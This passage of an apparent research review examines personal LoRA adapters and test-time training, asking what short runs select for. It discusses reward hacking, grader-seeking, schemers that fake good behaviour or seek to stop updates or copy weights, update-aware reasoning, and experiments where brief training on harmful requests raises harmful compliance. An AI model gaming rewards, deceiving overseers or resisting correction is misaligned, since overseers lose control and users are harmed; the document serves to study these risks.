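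The order reverses for people with long histories. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* compared the two methods on the most active users, with a different shared model, and OPPU reached 61.9% on movie tags while MTA reached 52.6%. Borrowed adapters seem to help most when a user has little data of her own. They also make selection only partly private, since much of her model's behavior comes from training on two other users' histories.

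Another design, *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), trains one shift in the model's internal activations on all users' data, which everyone shares, then a smaller additional shift for each user. On most tasks it matched or beat OPPU, with 92.3% fewer weights on average.

### Writing an adapter from a profile

Profile-to-PEFT creates a user's adapter without a training run for that user. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The shared model summarizes the user's history in words, and the software adds the past items most relevant to the current request. A fixed encoder turns this profile into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork combines the list with a label for each layer and matrix, and produces the adapter's *B* and *A* in a single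 pass.

Central training adjusts the hypernetwork *G*, whose own weights are *φ*, to minimize

*L*(*φ*) = E*ᵤ*[*L*(*W* + *G*(profile*ᵤ*; *φ*); later behaviour*ᵤ*)]

E*ᵤ* averages over many training users. For each one, the hypernetwork writes an adapter from the earlier part of the history, and the loss measures how well the adapted model predicts the later part. The gradient changes only *φ*. A new user's profile is therefore an input, much like a prompt, and no gradient step uses her data.

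Profile-to-PEFT took 0.57 seconds to generate an adapter, compared with about 20 seconds for an OPPU run. Its hypernetwork took seven and a half hours to train, which Tan and colleagues calculate is made up for in time saved after 1,450 users. It averaged 58.0% accuracy on classification tasks, against 56.8% for OPPU. It was better at movie tags (44.2% against 39.1%) but worse at news categories (71.6% against 78.1%). It did relatively well on people unlike those it was trained on, with 58.1% against 52.8%.

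It is less clear how personal these adapters are. When Tan and colleagues substituted a random user's profile, accuracy on the unusual users fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%, though it fell to 53.5% in a version with shuffled profiles. Some of the benefit may come from a better general adapter rather than from knowing the user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) provides separate support for the approach on a small model, Gemma 3 1B, with ROUGE-1 scores of 33.4 for one adapter shared by everyone, 33.5 for individually trained adapters and 34.8 for adapters from a hypernetwork.

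When a hypernetwork writes an adapter from a user's profile, selection moves back into central training. The adapter gets no feedback from that user's examples that could strengthen an unwanted tendency. If such a tendency does appear, either the hypernetwork learned it in central training or the profile triggered it. Developers can generate adapters for thousands of invented profiles and test them before release. But they can't test every profile, and Tan and colleagues warn that someone could craft one whose adapter makes the model subtly persuade or mislead the user.

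### Eight numbers per user

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* proposed a method called LINEUP in October 2026, based on similarities between users' adapters. LINEUP's designers at Samsung Semiconductor and Rice University trained separate OPPU adapters and measured how much the resulting weight changes had in common. They found that 32 directions, out of 4,096 possible ones, taken from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' changes, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

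Tan and colleagues had already found similarities of 0.4 to 0.7 between users' adapters, but they compared the *B* and *A* matrices directly. Two runs can look alike on that measure just because they started from the same random *A*. The LINEUP comparison uses the product *BA*, which is the actual change to the weights, so it avoids this problem. It shows that separate runs on the same shared model and task move the weights in similar directions, but not which behaviours those directions affect.

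LINEUP trains the common part centrally, as a bank of 32 rank-4 components. The user's history narrows the bank to a set of candidates, and each request then activates four components from it. There are 35,960 ways to choose four out of 32, and the mixing weights vary as well. A short personal code makes a final correction to the model's internal activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *aVc*

Here *h* is the activation at some layer and word, *a* sets where the correction applies, *V* is a matrix from central training, and *c* is the user's code of eight numbers. The software estimates *c* from the user's history and refines it with gradient steps on their examples, keeping everything else fixed. Each code takes 16 bytes, so nearly all of the 151 megabytes needed for 1,024 users goes to the shared parts. OPPU needs 8.6 gigabytes for the same number of users.

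The eight-number code adds little accuracy. On movie tags, LINEUP reached 63.4% without a code, 63.9% with the initial estimate and 64.5% after refinement. A user's own gradient steps added only about half a percentage point. Those steps can only move the model within an eight-dimensional space set by central training, so a private run has far less room to go wrong than one that adjusts 4.19 million free weights. But a flaw in the bank could affect everyone whose requests activate it.

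The table shows the movie-tag results from the LINEUP comparison. All methods used Llama-2-7B and the same active users, but LINEUP's designers ran the comparison.

| Design | Trained on the user's own data | Main place of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task training only | Nothing | Central run | 47.0% |
| Profile-to-PEFT | Nothing | Central run | 52.1% |
| MTA | A small adapter | Anchors' runs and the user's own | 52.6% |
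| OPPU | 4.19 million weights | The user's own run | 61.9% |
| PerFit | A small shift | Central run and the user's own | 63.2% |
| LINEUP | Eight numbers | Central run | 64.5% |

Accuracy does not rise steadily with the amount of private training. The best method uses almost none, but OPPU clearly beats Profile-to-PEFT, which uses none. A provider that wants good personalization could therefore end up with either kind of selection.

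### Mind Lab's case for millions of personal models

*On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) proposes a few shared models with a trillion weights each and millions of small adapters on top of them. The proposal depends on a small update being able to redirect abilities the shared model already has.

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from the attempts it makes. If a useful way of solving a problem turns up in 1 of 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 has a 6% chance of containing it, so most updates have no example of it to reinforce. If a stronger model finds it in 1 of 20 attempts, the chance is 96%. Mind Lab concludes that, on realistic budgets, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviours that already exist in a weak or unstable form. The adapter doesn't have to contain the ability, so it can be small, and the same adapter becomes more useful as the shared model improves.

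Mind Lab's main comparison measures how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score each model closed. Training all the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model closed 8.3% of the gap on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Training a rank-8 adapter on a 32-billion-weight model closed 20.6%, with about a twentieth as many trainable weights. Mind Lab notes that the comparison changes both model size and training method. The result fits the argument, but larger models may simply gain more from any training.

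A set of 216 runs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, provides more direct evidence. The best run with a rank-1 adapter, which has a single trainable direction per matrix, did about as well as the best runs at ranks 16 and 32. The rank-1 average was much lower because results depended heavily on the random seed. If one direction per matrix can be enough, most of the mathematical skill was presumably already in the model. However, the best of many runs tends to overstate performance, because picking the highest score also selects for luck.

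Mind Lab also trained an adapter on Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, using about a tenth of the computing power needed to train all the weights. This shows that such runs are feasible, but gives little evidence about whether they redirect old abilities or create new ones.

In 263 memory tests, adapters recalled information almost perfectly up to about one token per 1,000 trainable weights and failed almost completely above one per 100. By that measure, an adapter the size of OPPU's could reliably hold around 4,000 tokens, or a few pages. Mind Lab therefore proposes keeping facts in searchable text and using adapters for skills, habits and ways of acting. It notes that adapter memory is harder to inspect and edit than text, so the model's user-specific dispositions would be stored in the least readable part of the system.

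Mind Lab says its evidence suggests a direction and does not come from a deployed system. Most of it comes from controlled benchmarks and simulations, and the group has done little testing on real personal models because it lacks the computing power. Its software, MinT, built and checked a catalogue of a million adapters, but the serving tests used much smaller sets. One server process held up to 550 adapters in memory and ran up to 64 different adapters per batch.

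Even if the redirection argument is right, it offers limited reassurance about unintended changes. Mind Lab expects small updates to have disproportionately large effects on strong models, and the argument does not limit this to effects that a user or developer wants. The experiments measured skills such as mathematics and household tasks in a text game. They did not test whether a small run can redirect a model towards deception, or what the shared model would have to contain for that to happen.

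### Discarding, keeping or merging the changed weights

After a run, a service can discard the adapter, keep it for further training, or merge it into weights that other people receive.

Discarding an adapter, as most test-time training does, removes everything the run changed, including side effects that nobody noticed. Discarding is less effective when a hypernetwork generated the adapter, because the same profile and request will produce the same adapter again. An unwanted tendency would keep coming back until someone changed the profile or the hypernetwork.

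Keeping an adapter lets a service build on it. If Δ*ₙ* is the adapter after *n* runs and *D* is the new data, the next run starts from the old result:

Δ*ₙ*₊₁ = *T*(Δ*ₙ*, *D*)

Any side effect of one run then carries into the next. For each adapter, MinT records the version of the shared model it fits, the attempts that produced its latest update, and every saved version. The operator can use this record to resume training, return to an earlier version or retire the adapter. Going back helps only if somebody notices the problem and can tell which version introduced it. A service could instead retrain from the shared model on the user's whole history. This removes errors that built up across runs, but it reproduces any that come from the history itself.

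Merging adapters lets one user's training affect other users. In OPPU, a user's adapter affects only her, and deleting it removes the influence of her personal run. In MTA, an anchor's adapter becomes part of the model for every user whose history resembles the anchor's, and deleting it from the bank would not undo merges already made. Mind Lab mentions a more far-reaching future possibility, in which lessons from many adapters go back into the shared model itself.

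Merging could also carry one person's side effects to others. Li and colleagues measured task scores and not side effects, so this is an inference from how merging works. Suppose that training on anchor *a*'s history happened to raise the harmful-compliance rate by 10 percentage points, and that anchor *b*'s run had no such effect. For small changes to the weights, effects on behaviour add up roughly as the changes do. With the merging weights from the earlier example, the new user's model would comply more often by about

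0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 0 = 5.7 percentage points

although her own history had nothing to do with refusals. The final personal run would be unlikely to repair this. It trains only on her examples for the task, and its loss doesn't depend on how the model answers harmful requests.

In the main results, the anchors' adapters produced nearly all of the score for people whose data was not used to train them, so sharing adapters probably transfers unwanted habits as well as wanted ones.

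Merging more adapters would dilute a side effect that only one of them has. If the side effects of different runs were unrelated, their average would shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of adapters. But if every run weakened refusals a little, averaging would preserve the effect in full. The common directions reported in LINEUP make shared side effects more likely, though its analysis did not look at refusals.

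Merged adapters might also behave in ways that none of the originals did. If the software averages the *B* matrices and the *A* matrices separately, their product is

(0.57*Bₐ* + 0.43*Bᵦ*)(0.57*Aₐ* + 0.43*Aᵦ*)

Multiplying this out gives 0.32*BₐAₐ* and 0.18*BᵦAᵦ*, but also 0.25*BₐAᵦ* and 0.25*BᵦAₐ*. The last two products each combine one person's *B* with another person's *A*, and these combinations were never tried during either anchor's training. Averaging the full products *BA* avoids these terms but takes more space, because the result can have twice the rank. Tests of each anchor's adapter alone would not cover the mixed terms.

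## What a short training run can select for

Suppose a run trains an adapter on forty of a user's film tags. The run strengthens whatever in the model makes those tags more probable. The model could learn her habit of tagging every thriller "twist ending", get better at guessing what a person like her would say, or become more inclined to produce whatever its trainer seems to want. These tendencies might all fit the forty tags equally well but lead to different behaviour on other requests. To predict the outcome, one has to know how each tendency affects the training signal and how strong it already was in the shared model.

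### How a tendency gains influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general way to predict what training will select for. It treats a model's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the model that affect its actions, often only in certain contexts. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would considerably change the model's actions in many contexts. It gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns that cause highly rewarded actions.

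Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour actions the model expects to lead to a particular result. The result can be as trivial as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network has separate parts for wants and beliefs.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the code. They judge how well a motivation fits this training by how much reward an agent pursuing it would get. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests does well, but one that also satisfies faulty tests and tailors its code to the reward model's ratings does better. So if the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended is not the one that fits best.

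Training can strengthen a motivation that isn't about reward itself. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file where the software records its rewards. Editing the file wouldn't strengthen this motivation, because training uses the original number. But if the agent can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motivation just as it would strengthen a desire for reward.

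A trait can also spread because it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the weight that training gives the attempt. The average level of the trait then changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and the weight tend to be high together. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts flatter the user. Of those, 15 are correct, compared with 40 of the 80 plain ones. If only correct attempts count, flattery makes up 15 of the 55 that remain, or 27%, though the reward never measured flattery. A real gradient step moves the model only part of the way towards that figure.

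*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a simulation that uses a table of possible actions instead of a language model. Traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common, traits that were negatively correlated with it became less common, and a trait that no action displayed could not change. In a language model, behaviours share weights, so training on one kind of attempt can change behaviour that never appeared in any attempt, as in emergent misalignment.

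### Reward-seekers, schemers and patchworks

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that three kinds of motivation fit the coding agent's training about as well as anything could.

*Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something close to it in the causal chain through which a tendency gains influence. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, while an influence-seeker wants its own tendencies to keep shaping what the model does after release. If developers test a model by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour, a reward-seeker accepts, even though the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An influence-seeker declines in order to stay in use. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, there is no particular reason to think reward-seekers are the most likely kind of fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that the ways current models cheat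 on tasks, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, increasingly resemble fitness-seeking, though they are still somewhat incoherent.

*Schemers* want something that their influence could bring about later. The stock example is a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. A schemer's goal can vary by context. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that rarely schemes but has done so for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others. Training could also remove a schemer if it tries to copy its weights to another computer or mistakes a staged opportunity for a real one.

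A *patchwork* (Mallen and Shlegeris say "kludge") is a collection of narrow motivations that together earn a high reward. One might be to pass tests and another to score well with the reward model. A patchwork can also include fixed habits, and a typical one would be the invalid tool calls that Cursor's Composer learned to make on hard tasks. A patchwork can behave well in one setting and badly in another. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a model that was motivated to cheat on coding tasks but behaved as intended in conversation.

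Fitness-seekers and schemers both game their training, but most patchworks do not. All three can earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris list conflicting considerations about that prior. One general motive may take fewer weights to represent than dozens of specific ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. An enormous number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, so schemers may be more numerous among the possible outcomes. But a schemer has to work out each time why good behaviour serves its goal, and training may favour quicker routes to the same action. A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward might also lose its original goal through disuse. The intended motivation could have a high prior too, because developers describe it to the model at length.

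None of these considerations is quantified. Mallen and Shlegeris stress that even in central training, fit alone doesn't determine the result, because training stops well short of the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

### From central training to an adaptation run

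The behavioral selection model describes a long course of reinforcement learning followed by release. An adaptation run has far less time to overcome the prior. A few dozen gradient steps can strengthen a habit that the shared model already has in some form, but they are very unlikely to produce a new and elaborate motive.

Many personal adapters are trained without reinforcement learning. When the software trains on a user's old film tags, the model doesn't produce tags of its own to be scored, so a motive can't be rewarded for leading to good actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it raises the probability of the tags the user actually chose. The rule "tag thrillers as 'twist ending'" raises that probability directly, while a wish to please the trainer raises it only by leading to the same guess about her tags.

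The influence a schemer can gain is also different. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a schemer that does well in training gets to shape the model that everyone uses. If the software discards an adapter after one answer, good behaviour during the run secures influence over only that answer. A schemer already present in the shared model would still be there for the next query, whatever happened in the run. If the adapter is saved for one person, good behaviour could secure lasting influence over that person's assistant, and over other people's assistants too if the provider merged the adapter into their models.

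Developers also test a central model and adjust its training if they dislike the results. A reward-seeker that exploits its grader may do well in training and then fail such a test. Mallen and Shlegeris note that testing could favour schemers, which try to pass and so are less likely to fail. If nobody inspects a personal adapter, one that has learned to exploit its reward stays in use, and a schemer has no advantage over it.

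On balance, these differences make narrow habits the most likely product of a short run. These can include harmful habits, such as a tendency to agree with the user or to go along with any request.

### How quickly a rare behaviour can grow

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns from example answers, usually before reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how common various behaviours were in the Beam model after this stage with how common they were later. The early frequencies predicted the later ones fairly well, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Predictions improved when they also included how much reward each behaviour earned.

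Their formula comes from population genetics. Let *π* be the share of attempts that show a behaviour, and let *g* be the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, *L* = log(*π*/(1 − *π*)), then change at the rate

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηg* *π*(1 − *π*)

where *κη* is a constant for the whole training recipe. A rare behaviour grows slowly because few attempts contain it, so few attempts push the model towards it.

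If a run is just long enough to take a behaviour from 10% of attempts to 50%, the equation with the same *g* implies that a behaviour starting at 1% would need about 8 times as many steps to reach 50%, and one starting at 0.1% about 76 times as many. By the end of the original run, the behaviour that started at 0.1% would have reached only 0.101%. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the result, uses a toy model to illustrate a similar "rich-get-richer" effect.

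Holding *g* fixed somewhat underestimates how quickly rare behaviours can become more likely. If a rare behaviour were the only one that worked, its reward would stand out more from the rest of the group, and its probability would rise sooner. The model would still have to produce the behaviour before training could reinforce it, which is why Mind Lab expects reinforcement learning mostly to amplify what a model already does.

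### How much information a run carries

The rewards in a short run carry little information, which is another reason to doubt that the run could build something as complicated as a new goal. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a run makes 200 attempts and each earns a reward of 0 or 1, the rewards carry at most 200 bits. If 90% of the attempts succeed, each result is easier to predict and the total falls to about 94 bits. A typical personal adapter has 4.19 million weights, so almost everything in the trained adapter must come from the shared model, the prompts, the training method and the random numbers used in training, rather than from the rewards.

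A majority-vote reward uses no outside feedback. The attempts that decide the vote depend only on the weights, the prompts and the random numbers, so anyone who had those could calculate every reward. The run therefore can't bring in a fact or goal from outside unless it is in the prompts.

The argument is much weaker for next-word prediction, because text carries far more information than a row of ones and zeros. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on a user's writing, each token carries about 4.3 bits on average, so 10,000 tokens of old emails carry about 43,000 bits. That is plenty to convey the user's opinions, plans and way of treating people.

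Even for yes-or-no rewards, the argument limits only what a run can build from nothing. Selecting something the shared model already makes possible takes far less information. If a disposition has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, singling it out takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. Suppose each reward is twice as likely if the model has the disposition as if it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 999 and double with every reward, so after ten rewards they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. A run with 200 bits has about 20 times the information needed. However, this calculation assumes ideal inference, and the Beam formula suggests that real training uses feedback much less efficiently.

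For a training run to select for a disposition, the disposition must also affect the rewards. A schemer and an honest assistant would be equally likely to tag a user's films correctly, so the odds stay at 1 to 999 after 200 correct tags or two million. This is the main reason to doubt that a short run on an ordinary task would favour a hidden motive. It doesn't apply to a disposition that shows in the rewarded behaviour, such as a readiness to agree with the user.

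The random seed can determine which disposition emerges, even without outside information. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, using its own ratings as rewards. After each answer, the software asked the model to rate the answer from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria. The prompts were mostly about the model itself. Zhong did 60 runs, with 30 seeds for each of two wordings of the rating question, and used the same prompts in the same order every time.

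Before training, the model always said it was Qwen and denied having feelings. The 60 trained models all ended up somewhat different. Some talked about human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own draft as worthy of full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and its runs of 600 steps and 38,400 attempts are longer than most adaptation runs. It does show that self-reward can turn chance differences into distinct personalities, but it gives no sign that any of these models had a plan. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their approach loses much of its value when early accidents steer everything that follows, as may have happened in these runs.

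### Why varied training favours general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

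Suppose a run has 1,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, every update can reinforce both reward-seeking and a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, only 10 updates can reinforce each trick. All 1,000 can still reinforce reward-seeking, provided that strengthening it in one environment strengthens it in the others.

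*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, explores this trade-off in a toy model. Reward-seeking could win from a very low prior if training was varied enough. The boundary was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so offsetting each tenfold cut in the prior meant multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. This result comes from equations, not trained language models, but it agrees with the prediction from van der Weij and colleagues.

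A run on one person's film tags is about as narrow as training gets, so by this reasoning it should favour a film-tagging habit over any general strategy. A million such runs don't make the training more varied, because each adapter learns only from its own user's data. Training would become more varied if a provider used what many adapters had learned to update the shared model, as Mind Lab envisages, or if one user's adapter kept learning from her email, code, calendar and shopping, with a separate reward for each.

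How far a habit spreads beyond the task it was learned on also depends on the shared model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized cheating from one problem to others much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. A narrow training run that teaches one model to cheat only on similar problems could therefore make another more inclined to cheat in general.

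The best evidence that central training can instil a general strategy comes from a single long run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested how far each version's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. Because a model may not believe what a prompt says about its grader, they trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

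The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies write list comprehensions. If the first copy does so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against an invented EU rule, the gaps stayed small. Training had made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

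They also checked the measure on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap for Kimi K2.5, which had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, changed far less.

The same method also affected honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or task completion. The early version's honesty hardly depended on this belief, although both versions had gone through the same kind of training on invented documents. Training on text can evidently supply a belief about the grader, but here the inclination to act on that belief came from the long run before it. This strongly suggests that the same data may be harmless in a personal adapter on one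 shared model and have large effects on another.

Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that seeks a grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Their result is therefore evidence of growing reward-seeking, but it does not show whether there was any scheming.

### What scheming would require of a short run

Scheming requires a long-term goal, an understanding of training and an expectation that good behaviour will help achieve that goal. A short run could produce some of these more easily than others.

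A long-term goal is the hardest part to create. Training on film tags or majority votes rewards an answer as soon as it is complete, so caring about next month brings no extra reward. A companion app that rewarded its model whenever the user came back the next day would favour actions with delayed benefits, though the resulting goal might be only to bring that user back. Training on text could produce a long-term goal more easily. A shared model can already write convincingly as a character with long-term ambitions, and training on a novelist's drafts could make it take on such a character more often. The ambition would then come from the shared model, and the run would have made it more prominent.

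An understanding of training is easier for a model to acquire. OpenAI reports that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A short run could add details about how the model is trained. The adapters in Mind Lab's memory tests could hold a few pages of text, and a description of how a company retrains its assistant each night would fit in a paragraph. The invented documents about graders supplied details in much the same way.

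Mallen and Shlegeris expect that capable models could know a great deal about their training and still struggle to tell whether they are currently in training, in a test or in real use. A personal assistant that learns from every conversation doesn't face part of that problem, because every conversation is real use and may also be training. A schemer in that position couldn't wait for a later period without updates, so it would have to behave well indefinitely or look for an action that later updates couldn't undo.

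To expect good behaviour to serve its goal, a model must connect its present actions with changes to its weights, and those changes with its goal. At least one current model sometimes makes the first connection unprompted. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard behavioural tests in which GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for training, that a bad action could therefore become more likely in future, and what kind of agent it wanted to be. The tests did not mention training or future models.

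Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. A model that faked good behaviour to protect its goals would need this ability. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, so the examples are evidence of the ability without the bad purpose. Their best guess is that the ability developed from elaborate reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning.

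If that guess is right, update-aware reasoning comes from long central training, and every adapter built on such a model would inherit it. It would be unlikely to arise in a short run, because the model would have to produce the reasoning in some of its few attempts, and those attempts would have to receive more reward than the others. If the software discards the adapter after the run, any expectation that the change will carry into a future model would also be false. A model could still act on that expectation if it had no information that the adapter would be discarded.

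To create scheming from nothing, a short run would need to produce all of these parts together, on a task where an honest model earns the same reward. That seems very unlikely in training on film tags, majority votes or a user's emails. But if the shared model already has the parts, a run could bring them out by changing how often the model takes on an ambitious character or thinks about its own training, which takes far less selection than building them.

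### Is learning in use different from ordinary training?

One can argue that learning during use raises no new question of principle. Suppose a model updates its weights after every batch of data and is about to answer batch *n*. Its weights are the same as if a developer had trained it on batches 1 to *n* − 1 in a laboratory and then released it. If training for that long can produce a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, so can learning for that long in use. The remaining difference is that laboratory training usually takes place in a closed environment, whereas a model that learns in use is already acting on the world and is therefore more dangerous.

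Continued learning can correct a model that starts to misbehave, but developers can always do that by retraining it. Neither helps in the cases that matter most, where the first bad action does irreparable damage. A model with a hidden aim might also keep giving the required answers until it found a way to stop the updates.

The equivalence holds for each user of a personal service, because it depends only on the order of calculations. Running a service with a million personal adapters is equivalent to giving a model a little extra training in a million different ways, on data that nobody has read, and releasing each version to one customer without testing it. No careful developer would release a central model that way. The weights are equivalent, but the personal versions skip the inspection that normally comes between training and release. Tests of the shared model were run on the weights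 before the extra steps.

In terms of size, a personal run of 40 steps can be treated as 40 more steps at the end of a very long central run. Most people would doubt that those steps could turn an honest model into a schemer, and the arguments about rare behaviours and hidden motives support that doubt. Forty steps could still wear away a habit such as refusal. The comparison with a short run no longer applies if the software keeps training the same adapter for two years.

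The reply about irreparable damage is also somewhat weaker when only one person receives the changed model. If her adapter starts giving poor advice, the service can delete it and stop most of the harm. This is less reassuring if the assistant can send money or delete files on her behalf.

The differences in data matter more. One person's odd reactions count for little among the millions used in central training, but they are the whole signal in a personal run. Suppose a user tends to accept confident answers without checking them and to reject cautious ones. Training on her reactions would reward confidence whether or not the answers were right, by the same arithmetic that spread flattery in the earlier example. She would then be reacting to a more confident model, and the next run would train on those reactions.

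## What unlabelled updates do to refusals and habits

An adaptation run can also change habits unrelated to its task. Refusal is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can compare how often the model complies with harmful requests before and after a run. In most of the experiments below, the model trains on the text of a request alone or on its own majority answer, with no label for whether to refuse.

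### Training on the request itself

Antonelli and colleagues tested the simplest case. For each of 50 harmful requests, they trained a model to predict the words of the request, with no answer attached. The updated model then wrote ten answers to the request, and they counted the request as fulfilled if at least one answer complied. They restored the original weights after each request. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate for seven models with LoRA adapters.

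| Model | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

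Antonelli and colleagues report that the average rises from 4% to 17%. The 17% is the average of each model's highest result, whichever number of steps produced it. That suits a study of what an attacker could achieve, but a provider would choose one setting in advance, so the averages in the bottom row are a better guide to accidental harm. Taking the highest of four results also inflates the figure by chance. If a model's true rate stayed at 4%, the highest result from four independent tests of 50 requests each would still average about 7%.

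Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so the small changes in the Qwen3-32B row aren't meaningful. Qwen2.5-7B went from fulfilling one request to fulfilling 19, which is too large a change to be luck. The pattern also held on a second list of 100 requests, where the average rose from 5% to 20% after one step and was 9% after ten.

It looks odd that ten steps did less than one. The runs also differed in step size, however, because Antonelli and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each number of steps, and they did so on one of their hostile conditions. A rough index of how far a run moves the model is the learning rate times the adapter's scaling factor times the number of steps. For Qwen2.5-7B this gives

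- one step: 0.0002 × 64 × 1 = 0.0128
- ten steps: 0.00005 × 16 × 10 = 0.0080

so the single step was probably the larger change. The index also bears on the models that seemed resistant. It never exceeds 0.003 for Gemma 7B, Llama 3 70B or Qwen3-32B, while each of the four models that became clearly more compliant had at least one run above 0.0035. Gemma did become more compliant, from 10% to 18%, when one step changed all its weights instead of an adapter. Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the two largest models separately, and they acknowledge that doing so might have produced a larger effect. Size may protect a model, but these runs can't separate it from gentler training.

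They also ran the test through Tinker, Thinking Machines' commercial training service. After five or ten steps on the plain request, neither Qwen3-8B nor the much larger gpt-oss-120b gave a single harmful answer. This is only mildly reassuring, because Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers had reached only 2% at those step counts on the researchers' own machines, which left little for the service to prevent.

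Broken output can also inflate such measurements. A model that has just trained on one sentence may repeat it endlessly, or announce a tutorial and then write nothing. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs from their experiments, and the model that judged harmfulness labelled all 50 unsafe. They therefore added a check for whether an answer has any real content, and their reported rates include only answers that pass it. The judge still makes mistakes on ordinary answers, and counting a request as fulfilled when any of ten answers succeeds magnifies them. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, about 10% of requests would appear fulfilled even if all ten answers to each were harmless.

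None of this fully explains why learning to predict a harmful request would make a model answer it. Hu and colleagues found that the gradient for predicting a question usually agrees with the gradient for predicting its answer, which suggests one possible reason. A compliant reply shares more words and ideas with the request than an apology does, so the update may favour it.

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is a control experiment by Feng, Qu and colleagues in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026). They simulated a chat service that updates an adapter on each message, using Hu and colleagues' rule, and keeps the adapter until the conversation ends. In the control, a user sends the same harmful request twelve times, and the adapter trains on it eleven times before the final answer. For three of the four models, the rate was within 2 percentage points of the rate for the same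 conversation on frozen weights. For one of these, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and the only 2026 model in the test, it rose from 1% to 2%. For the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4% to 26%.

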